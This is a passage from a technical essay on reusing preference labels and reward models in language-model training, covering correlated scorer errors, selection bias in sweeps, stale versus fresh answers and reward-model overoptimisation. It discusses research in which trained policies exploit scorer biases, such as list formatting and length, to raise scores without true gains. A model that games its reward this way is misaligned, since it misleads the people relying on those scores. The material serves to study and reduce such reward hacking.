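A developer can't see this from the spread between runs. The shared part of the error shifts every rating by the same amount, so the variance of the ratings around their average is only the remaining $0.4s^2$. The standard error calculated from that spread is $0.09s$, but the typical error in the average is $0.78s$, nearly nine times as large.

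Repeating runs with new seeds measures how much training varies, but it can't expose a labelling error. If a scorer gives bulleted lists too much credit, all 50 models trained on its labels will learn to write lists and get inflated ratings for them, and their close agreement will make the result look reliable.

The shared part of the error cancels when the developer compares two runs. The difference between their errors has variance $2(1-r)s^2$, or $0.8s^2$ here, compared with $2s^2$ if the errors were independent. This is a statistical reason to keep labels fixed in controlled comparisons. But the shared error cancels only if both runs benefit from it equally. If one run has a weaker KL penalty and so produces more lists, the extra credit for lists will look like an effect of the weaker penalty.

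Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that adding more scorers and watching for disagreement can't detect errors that all the scorers share. Each rating of an answer can be written as true quality plus error. If we add any quantity $h$ that averages zero over the possible answers to true quality and subtract it from every scorer's error, all the ratings stay the same, and so do the disagreements between them.

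For example, suppose half of the answers contain a list, and let $h$ be +1 for those answers and −1 for the others. Either lists make answers better by that amount, or every scorer overrates answers with lists by that amount. The ratings are identical in both cases, so the developer can't determine which is true by analyzing them.

The developer needs evidence from outside the scorers, such as human judgments or a program that checks answers. That evidence also has errors, which make the scorers' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose four scorers make independent errors with variance 1, and the developer measures them against a human rating whose error also has variance 1. The human's error enters all four measurements, so the scorers' errors appear to have a correlation of 0.5.

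Afrin and Shihab show that using two outside ratings with independent errors removes this distortion. Good outside ratings are hard to find, though. They found that rankings from two held-out learned judges from different model families correlated at 0.42 on school maths problems and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They also derived a guaranteed upper limit on the error left in a combined rating. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs.

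### How much error reward models share

The value $r = 0.6$ was an assumption. The classic study of shared errors in reward models is Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues' *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

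On answers like those in the training data, the 25 reward models performed almost equally well. For summarisation, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They diverged when the researchers used them to pick the best of several answers. On two of the tasks, two reward models from different pretraining seeds picked different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining seed gave higher scores to each other's picks than reward models from other seeds did. Some of the error therefore comes from pretraining, and retraining a reward model from the same checkpoint does not remove it.

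On summarisation, the answers picked by averaging five reward models from different pretraining seeds beat the starting policy's answers 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% when the five models shared a pretraining seed and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Averaging the reward models' scores did not remove every error. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of preferred answers contained lists, and the share was about the same for rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to around 50% with three of the five reward models and with the averaged score. Training on the averaged score also doubled the length of summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy produces outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

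Those reward models all came from one model family. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based reward models gave relatively high ranks to words about achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference persisted when the team trained its own reward models on identical preference data with identical settings, so the labels can't explain it. The team traced it to the probabilities that the underlying language models give to those words. Every run trained with one of these reward models is therefore exposed to its bias, whichever labels were used.

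Many developers now prompt a general language model to act as a judge instead of training a reward model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine such judges from seven model families on 1,000 preference pairs with known answers. Their errors correlated at 0.44 on average, so the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. If the judges had been independent, with the same individual error rates, their majority vote would have been right 99.5% of the time.

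Kohli also had the judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors on this task correlated at 0.39. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, so mixing companies helped less than one might expect.

The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have overtaken them, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied a different kind of task, rough numerical estimation, and found correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between models' errors, using measures that limit the influence of extreme items. Errors were not detectably more similar among models from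 the same family. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the shared error by only 5.3%, so a bad answer key wasn't the main cause.

Afrin and Shihab's panel of four learned judges provided about as much information as 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors. They measured these errors against another learned judge, so the true correlation may be lower.

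All of these figures describe different scorers rating the same items. None measures the correlation between training runs that share one set of labels. That correlation is likely to be higher because the runs share a scorer. The 0.6 figure is therefore probably not an overestimate.

### Picking the best of many runs

The purpose of a sweep is to choose a run, and choosing favours runs that the scorer overrates. Suppose that true quality and the scorer's error each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that they are independent. On average, the results are:

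| Runs in the sweep | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average only half of any lead in score reflects better quality. The sweep is still worth doing, since its winner beats an average run by 1.32 in quality. But the winner's lead in score is twice as large, and the developer usually misses the best run. Increasing the number of runs from 20 to 100 raises the winner's score by 0.91 and its quality by 0.45.

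If the error came from an unlucky choice of test prompts, rating the winner again on new prompts would lower its score to about 1.32. This check would not reveal an error in the scorer itself, because the scorer would overrate the same habits and give the winner about 2.64 again.

When a developer picks the best of several runs, an error that all runs share does less harm than one that varies between them, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change which run wins. If the error still has a variance of 1 but correlates at 0.6 across runs, the winner of 20 runs has a true quality of 1.58, compared with 1.32 when the errors are independent. The developer picks a better run but still doesn't know the shared error, which has a standard deviation of 0.77.

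Afrin and Shihab give a general limit for errors whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. Leaving aside any offset common to all candidates, the expected overstatement of the winner is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

where $v$ bounds the spread of the errors and $K$ is the number of candidates. With $v=1$ the limit is 2.45 for 20 candidates, 3.03 for 100 and only 4.29 for 10,000. They derived it for choosing among answers, but the proof works equally well for runs that meet its conditions.

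The limit also holds when the developer chooses new candidates based on earlier scores, provided that each new candidate's error still averages zero given everything the developer has seen. A sweep can easily break this condition. If the first ten runs suggest that a weaker KL penalty raises scores, the developer will try even weaker ones, moving toward the settings where the scorer is least reliable.

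Selection can miss many correct answers. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and five learned judges rated them. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems, but the answer with the highest average rating was correct for only 10%. More complex weightings of the judges didn't reliably improve on the plain average. This was a hard test, as only about 3% of the model's answers were correct.

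### One scorer in three roles

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues used the same scorer to label the corpus and to rate the finished models. They chose the learning rate and batch size by training loss, so the ratings didn't affect those settings. But the average rating was one of two criteria they used to choose the threshold between good and bad text and the settings specific to each loss function.

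The other criterion was KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model (for code, they used a version of Codex). They estimated it from 4,096 texts written by the larger model, by measuring how much less probable those texts were under the model being tested. It rises when a model repeats itself or loses variety, so it guards against choosing a model that gets low toxicity scores by writing bland text. But it doesn't measure toxicity, so it can't show which toxic sentences the scorer misses.

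Selection probably did little harm here, because measured toxicity fell by a factor of 13 and picking a lucky threshold can hardly produce a drop that large. Toxicity that the scorer consistently misses is more worrying. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of an ordinary model's sentences are toxic, and that the scorer detects 1.4% but tags the other 0.6% "good" because they are sarcastic. If training removes 92% of the detected toxic sentences and none of the sarcastic ones, measured toxicity falls from 1.4% to 0.11%, again a factor of 13, while true toxicity falls from 2% to 0.71%, a factor of less than 3.

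More testing with the same scorer wouldn't reveal this. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that provoke bad text, over ten rounds. The feedback-trained models mostly resisted these prompts much better than ordinary ones, but the original scorers rated those responses too.

The paper's Python experiment is less exposed to this problem because its scorer follows written rules, and anyone can look up why a line lost points. The rules, such as the limit on line length, apply in the same way whoever wrote the code, whereas Detoxify has to extrapolate from online comments to web documents and to whatever a new model writes. As long as the goal is to follow the style guide, a model has little scorer error to exploit.

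The rules are also an incomplete measure of good code, because a tidy program can still give the wrong answer. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, the models trained with feedback generally did worse than the ordinary model. Only filtering closed the gap, and only on the measure that allows 100 attempts per problem.

### Starting each run from the last one

An error can also build up when each run begins with the model that the previous run produced. By the formula in the derivation of DPO, training multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Suppose answers with some odd trait, such as bringing up goblins for no reason, get a reward bonus of $\Delta$ and otherwise score like the rest. Each round then multiplies the odds of the trait by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, and after $n$ rounds

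$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \cdot e^{n\Delta/\beta}$$

If $\Delta/\beta = 0.7$, the odds double every round. A trait that starts in 0.1% of answers reaches about 3.2% after five rounds and 52% after ten. If every run restarts from the base policy instead, the trait stays near 0.2% however many runs there are.

With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward bonus of only 0.07 is enough to double a trait's frequency from 0.1% to 0.2% in the first round. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that bonus corresponds to preferring the answer with the trait 51.7% of the time, other things being equal. The increase is also hard to detect, because a developer would need about 12,000 answers from each model for the difference to be two standard errors from zero.

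Chaining runs in this way weakens the KL penalty even though its coefficient $\beta$ stays the same, because each round penalises distance only from the previous round's model. Five rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ therefore end at the same policy as one round from the base model with $\beta = 0.02$.

The calculation assumes that each round reaches its optimum and that the bonus never changes. A frozen reward model nearly meets the second assumption, but a refreshed one might remove or increase the bonus. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit leanings from their base model, so an increase is a concern, at least if the developer builds each new reward model on the latest policy.

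### The theory of reused test sets

Statisticians have studied a related problem, in which an analyst uses one test set to judge many models. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, ask how many examples the analyst needs to estimate $m$ averages, such as the accuracies of $m$ models, each to within $\tau$. If the analyst fixes all the models before seeing any results, a number of order $\ln m/\tau^2$ is enough. More exactly, with $n$ examples and probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate is within

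$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the truth. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.0 for 100 models and 2.5 for 10,000.

These bounds fail if the analyst chooses each model after seeing how earlier ones did. It is then safe to use a separate part of the test set for each model, but with 100 models, that leaves 100 examples each, and the bound grows from 2 points to 20. Dwork and colleagues show that if the analyst keeps using plain averages on the whole test set, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to $m$ instead of $\ln m$.

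A simple attack shows how reusing labels can inflate a test score. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so no model can be expected to beat 50% on new examples. An analyst tests 1,000 models that guess at random on 10,000 examples, reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50%, and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. After this single use of the test results, the combined model gets about 60% on the test set but still 50% on new examples.

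Combining models in this way is plausible. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that a natural attack of this kind produces something close to boosting, a standard method for combining weak models. It also finds that overfitting becomes harder as the number of possible labels grows, and preference data usually has only two.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, name hyperparameter tuning as a prominent case of adaptive reuse and propose a remedy called Thresholdout, which lets the analyst use the test set only through an algorithm. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm compares the model's average results on the training data and the test set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the algorithm returns a value with random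 noise added. Each reply reveals very little about the test set, so the analyst can submit a number of models exponential in $n$, as long as they overfit no more than about $n^2$ times.

### Image benchmarks and Kaggle

In practice, reusing test sets has caused much less overfitting than the worst case allows. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, splits each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. In 2014, however, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting, and *The Ladder* (2015) mentions numerous forum posts about inflated public scores.

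*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings across 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variance.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for about a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set, which at first looks like severe overfitting.

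The order of the models hardly changed, however. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet. The later and better models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by including only the easiest of their candidate images.

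One reason for this robustness may be that image models make similar predictions. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues, from theory and experiments, that this similarity lets researchers reuse a test set more times before its results become unreliable. A lucky high score is less likely among a hundred similar models than among a hundred unrelated ones. The same effect raised the winner's true quality from 1.32 to 1.58 in the sweep example.

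### When the scorer is also the training target

I think only part of this reassurance carries over to preference labels. The theory and the benchmark studies deal with the difference between a sample and the population it came from. If a scorer supplied the labels, the population average is also an average of the scorer's ratings. Thresholdout would then help estimate that average accurately, even if it differs from what the ratings are meant to measure.

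Recht and colleagues collected new images and had people label them. A developer who writes new prompts but keeps the old scorer is running a much weaker check, because the ranking of the runs would change little even if the scorer had overrated the winner for using lists. In the toxicity experiment, each model wrote its own samples, so the measurement reused the scorer but no test examples.

Training on the scorer's ratings also applies far more optimization pressure than testing models on a benchmark. In the ImageNet studies, developers saw a test score occasionally. A reinforcement learning run of 1,000 steps with 512 answers per step collects 512,000 ratings, and every step moves the policy towards the answers that scored well. The slow growth of $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ gives little reassurance here, because the scorer's errors have helped shape the distribution that the policy's later answers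 come from.

Eisenstein and colleagues came close to testing label reuse across a sweep of training runs. They trained policies with several KL coefficients and rated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. As the KL penalty weakened, the training objective kept improving, but in many cases the larger reward model's ratings fell. Ratings from PaLM 2, a prompted language model that hadn't trained on those preference data, showed more overoptimisation than the larger reward model's did. A developer who chose among these policies by training reward could therefore pick a badly overoptimised one, and a second reward model trained on the same labels would detect only some of the overoptimisation.

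That experiment varied the reward models and the KL coefficient but not the labels, and it used language models as judges. A direct test would collect two or more independent sets of labels for the same answers, run the same sweep on each, and have people compare the winners. If the best settings differed between sweeps, or if the gains were much smaller in people's ratings than in the scorer's, the difference would measure the harm from reusing one set of labels.

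For a cheaper check, a developer with one set of labels can use the stored scorer to narrow 100 runs down to one, then have people compare that run's answers with those of a default run. With about 400 comparisons, a true win rate of 55% is two standard errors above an even split. The developer must not then use those judgments to choose the next round of settings, because that would make them another reused test set.

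## Experiments with stored and fresh answers under the same reward model

To measure the harm from stale answers alone, an experiment has to keep the scorer fixed and change only the age of the answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment at Meta in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied its latest weights into the model that wrote the training answers.

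### Refreshing answers every 1, 5, 10 or 100 steps

In the "never" condition, the chatbot generated every answer with its weights from before training, as in a stored dataset. At the other extreme, the researchers copied the weights after every training step, so the chatbot always learned from its own latest answers. The remaining runs refreshed the answers every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

They trained separate models for chat and for maths. The chat prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A frozen reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the preference pair. For maths, a program checked each final answer against a reference, and they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one.

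The researchers evaluated the chat models on AlpacaEval, with win rates adjusted for answer length, and on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks use a language model as judge, and the researchers ran each with two OpenAI models, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o. Math500 measures the percentage of maths problems solved.

| Answers refreshed | AlpacaEval (GPT-4-1106) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4-1106) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) | Math500 |
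|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Never | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Every 100 steps | – | – | – | – | 58.9 |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 | – |
| Every step | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |

(Two column headings in the paper's main chat results appear to be swapped, judging by the error format and by a later table. The figures above correct for this.)

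Stored answers improved the chatbot on every measure, but fresh ones improved it much more. On AlpacaEval with GPT-4-1106, refreshing at every step scored 29.9 points higher than using stored answers, and refreshing every 10 steps scored 28.4 points higher. Periodic refreshing also achieved over 90% of the gain from refreshing at every step on two of the other three chat measures. On the third, Arena-Hard with GPT-4o, the gain over stored answers was 12.2 points when refreshing at every step, 11.6 when refreshing every 5 steps, and only 4.8 when refreshing every 10. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the 5-step run did worse than the 10-step run on AlpacaEval. The published error ranges cover variation in the evaluation, but not variation between repeated training runs.

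The maths result is the cleaner evidence on the effect of stale answers, because a correct solution stays correct however much the policy changes. Training on stored answers still scored about 5 points lower on Math500 than refreshing the answers every 100 steps, which did as well as refreshing them at every step.

The choice of DPO doesn't seem to explain the gap. The researchers also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with the average of a group of fresh answers. GRPO scored 75.2 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4-1106 and 58.1 on Math500, much closer to DPO with fresh answers than to DPO with stored ones.

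The researchers sometimes updated the reference model along with the model writing the answers. As with chained runs, this weakens the KL penalty, so some policies may have gained partly because they could move further from the starting point.

Refreshing every 10 steps reduces waiting time because the generating model can write answers for the next 10 steps in parallel. Each run still needs its own answers and scores, so the labels can't be reused across runs.

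### What the independent judges settle

Lanchantin and colleagues used Athene-RM-8B both to label the chat answers and to select a checkpoint from each run. They kept the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted Athene score on about 470 held-out prompts. A policy that exploited Athene's errors could therefore have benefited in both training and checkpoint selection.

The policies trained on fresh answers also scored higher with the GPT-4 judges, which were not used in training or selection, so the gain is unlikely to consist only of errors peculiar to Athene. But the judges may share some of Athene's errors, and no human raters compared the models. The size of the effect also depends on the judge. Stored answers produced 46% of the total AlpacaEval gain from refreshing at every step when GPT-4-1106 was the judge, and 24% when GPT-4o was.

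Answers grew longer during the chat runs with fresh answers because Athene tends to reward length. Length adjustments in checkpoint selection and AlpacaEval reduce the effect on the results, but they can't correct for tendencies that nobody measured.

A model can also achieve a high win rate while getting worse at other tasks. The chat model trained on fresh answers beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o, 62.8 to 43.5. But its Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0, while the larger model scored 67.2. Training on chat and maths together avoided this drop, giving 65.6 on AlpacaEval and 57.3 on Math500. So fresh answers make a policy better at what the scorer rewards, but the developer still has to check its other abilities.

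### Earlier tests of why fresh answers help

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared "offline" training, which uses stored answers, with "online" training, which uses answers from the current policy. Their paper, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two at equal KL divergence from the starting policy.

A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters simulated human judgement and relabelled the answer pairs in four public datasets. The offline runs trained 770-million-parameter policies directly on these pairs. The online runs first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label the policy's new answers. Both used the same loss, which is closely related to DPO's, and neither had any information from the gold model beyond its labels on those pairs. Online training generally gave better policies at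 the same KL divergence, and its best policies were better than the best offline ones on all four datasets.

The researchers then tested five possible explanations. The first was that online training may cover a wider range of answers. To test this, they saved all the answers and labels from an online run and trained a new policy on them. With the data in its original order, the new run reproduced the old one apart from numerical noise, and light shuffling did no harm. Training on the same data in random order worked little better than training on the ordinary stored pairs, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, where it came close to online training.

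This is a problem for a developer who wants to save the answers from one good run and reuse them across a sweep. Even if the saved answers include all the right comparisons, a policy trained with a different learning rate will receive many of them too early or too late.

Their other tests gave these results:

- **Answer quality.** Pairs written by a fully trained online policy improved the starting policy only slightly, even though the gold model had labelled them. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting policy worked better.
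- **Accuracy at ranking pairs.** Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly, while online policies ranked about half or fewer correctly and yet wrote better answers. A developer who picks a run by its accuracy on the stored pairs may pick a poor writer.
- **The loss function.** The gap remained on most datasets when the policy simply imitated the better answer in each pair. With this loss, however, the shuffled online data did about as well as online training.
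- **Model size.** Policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The models were small by current standards, and the gold model only simulated human judgement. But the tolerance for light shuffling agrees with the later finding that answers can be a few steps old without much loss.

### Reusing recent answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning systems often train on slightly old answers to save time. If some chips generate answers while others update the policy, neither group has to wait for the other, but the policy will have changed by the time it trains on an answer.

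Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, tested how training on older answers affected Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on maths problems. They capped the number of policy updates between generating an answer and training on it. Higher caps slowed learning over the first 400 steps, most clearly with a cap of eight.

This result may not conflict with the maths runs that refreshed every 100 steps without losing performance, because Li and colleagues measured the speed of early learning, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues compared finished models. The training methods also differ, and how much one update changes a policy depends on the learning rate and batch size. A developer therefore shouldn't copy a refresh interval from another project.

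Li and colleagues found that much of the delay came from finished answers waiting in a queue. Discarding surplus answers from the queue improved average accuracy by 18.7% over unfiltered training in the same amount of time. It also matched training that waits for fresh answers, while using 47.1% less chip time.

Discarding answers purely by age would have introduced a bias against harder problems, whose answers are often longer and take more time to write. The researchers therefore also measured how much the policy's probabilities for the tokens already written had changed during generation. If the probabilities had barely changed, they gave little weight to the time spent writing.

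Other methods keep the old answers but limit their influence. M2PO restricts the average squared importance weight, the same quantity that reduced the effective number of pairs in the length example. VCPO adapts the learning rate to the effective sample size. Both are meant for answers from earlier in the same run, so they offer little support for reusing stored answers from a previous year's model.

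### When fixed pairs from other models work

Some of the best evidence for stored answers comes from pairs that the policy did not help write. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) treated answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as preferred and answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version as rejected, without having a judge look at them. They then used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that was about as good as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

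The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data gave 63.0, although that data's answers came from much stronger models and its GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000. When asked to judge the new pairs, GPT-4o agreed 80.5% of the time with the rule that the larger model's answer is better.

A toy experiment helps explain how weak answers can improve a stronger model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1. Fixed pairs can teach a useful direction without showing how far to go. Here the policy learned to add headings and continued until nearly every word was one, even though the labels were correct by the experiment's own definition.

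The method worked only under certain conditions. In tests with 21 pairs of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap between the two answers grew, until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. The preferred answers also couldn't be much weaker than the policy's own. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote them, the average score reached only 59.3. Training on pairs in which a 72-billion-parameter model's answer was preferred to that of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because both answers were far better than the policy's own, so training taught it to avoid good behaviour.

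*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI used the same idea in its open reasoning models. Training the model further to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B made it worse, but pairing those answers with ones from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B made them useful for DPO. The developers trained for a single pass and tried different learning rates and amounts of data, because stopping early mattered. The fixed pairs did not replace fresh answers, which they used for reinforcement learning after DPO. Reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than without it.

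Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) had much less success in a later study, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model, on several such datasets, each written by one pair of models, and its score over four benchmarks fell by 0.14 points on average. When they used the same prompts but took answers from many models and had a language-model judge rank them, the score rose by 4.80 points.

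They blame habits of style that reveal which model wrote an answer. Suppose the larger model uses a certain feature with probability $p_c$ and the smaller one with probability $p_r$. If the two write independently, the accuracy of guessing the preferred answer from that feature alone is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 60% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%, bullet points identify the preferred answer 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't make bullet points less predictive. For one pair of models, a simple classifier given only formatting features separated preferred from rejected maths answers perfectly. Policies trained on pairs from two models ranked their training pairs correctly more often than policies trained on the judged data, but did worse on the benchmarks.

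Using nine models to write the answers, still without a judge, improved the average result for three of the four policies. Gemma2-2B improved the most, with its gain rising from 0.82 to 2.00 points. All four policies still did worse than with the judged data.

It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Geng and colleagues had also matched the original preference data when training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 55.0 to 54.8. Curci and colleagues used different pairs of models to write the answers, trained mostly smaller policies, and tested on fewer benchmarks. A developer would be wise to test a fixed-pair dataset on the intended policy before using that dataset for a sweep.

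Both studies compared one stored dataset with another. They show that cheap stored pairs can sometimes match expensive ones, but neither study compared stored pairs with answers refreshed during training.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) is slightly more relevant because it includes the kind of sweep that stored labels are meant for. The researchers trained 225 models with each of four methods, including DPO. In the chat experiments, they used scores from one fixed reward model and compared a dataset's original answers with new ones written by the starting policy. They generated the new answers only once, before training, as in the "never" condition of the Meta experiment.

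The better choice depended on where the supplied answers came from. Most methods did best with the supplied answers on Magpie-Air, where a stronger model had written them, and with new answers on UltraFeedback, where the supplied answers were worse than the starting policies' own. The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. For the researchers' own method on Magpie-Air, new answers did better with a fairly strong penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), but supplied answers with a very weak penalty ($\beta = 0.003$) gave the best result overall. Matrenok and colleagues warn that the weak-penalty setting would not be stable in a large training pipeline. A sweep that picks the setting with the highest score on a narrow task may therefore make stored answers look safer than they are.

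### Conservative offline training before online training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a strong KL penalty during training on stored pairs leaves developers less protected when they move on to fresh answers. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$, then trained each resulting policy on fresh answers to school maths problems. This second stage maximised the average score from three small frozen reward models, and they measured true quality by the share of correct final answers.

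Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which the reward models' score, relative to its starting value, was above accuracy relative to its own starting value. It rose with the strength of the first-stage penalty:

| First-stage $\beta$ | Cumulative damage |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

The researchers can't attribute this rise to the first stage, because they also scaled the KL penalty in the second stage with the same $\beta$. They report no repeated runs, and three unrelated results would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. They also drew the second-stage training prompts from the benchmark's test set, so the accuracy figures don't measure performance on new problems.

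The damage measure is also a problem because it counts a negative gap between the two relative scores as zero. The gap was negative most of the time, meaning that accuracy had risen more than the reward models' score. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, it reached about minus three million. The formula gives roughly that value if measured accuracy started at exactly zero and later reached about 36%, because it then divides by a tiny constant. If that happened, any correct answers at an evaluation would have hidden almost all the damage in that run, so its low total is little evidence that the damage was small.

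The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's answers less varied, which makes the reward models easier to exploit. But the variety they measured was almost the same in all three policies after the first stage, and their derivation implies that variety should increase with $\beta$. A strong offline penalty may still fail to protect later online training, but testing this would take repeated runs with an identical second stage.

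## Experiments with frozen and retrained reward models

The Meta experiment kept the reward model fixed and varied the age of the answers. It is harder to test when a frozen reward model stops tracking quality, because this requires true ratings of answers from every stage of training, and most projects cannot afford that many human judgments. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from simulations in which a model replaces the human raters.

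### A gold reward model and the overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for these simulations:

1. Treat the scores of one large reward model as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters.
2. Have the policy write pairs of answers, and always mark the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 pairs and kept a tenth for testing.
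3. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Freeze the proxy, optimise the policy against it, and track both scores.

The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

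$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting policy has a score of zero, $\alpha$ reflects how much the policy gains as it moves, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) For best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, the curve is $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$.

The first curve peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and returns to zero at $\log d = \alpha/\beta$. Between these two points, $d$ grows by a factor of $e$, so the KL divergence grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. On this curve, if the gold score peaks at 20 nats, a policy at 148 nats would be no better than the starting one. For best-of-$n$, the corresponding factor is 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), then used it to predict results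 up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

For a developer with a fixed set of labels, the most relevant results in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" are those on data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times instead of once left the gold score unchanged, whereas four times as many labels improved it substantially. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though the researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

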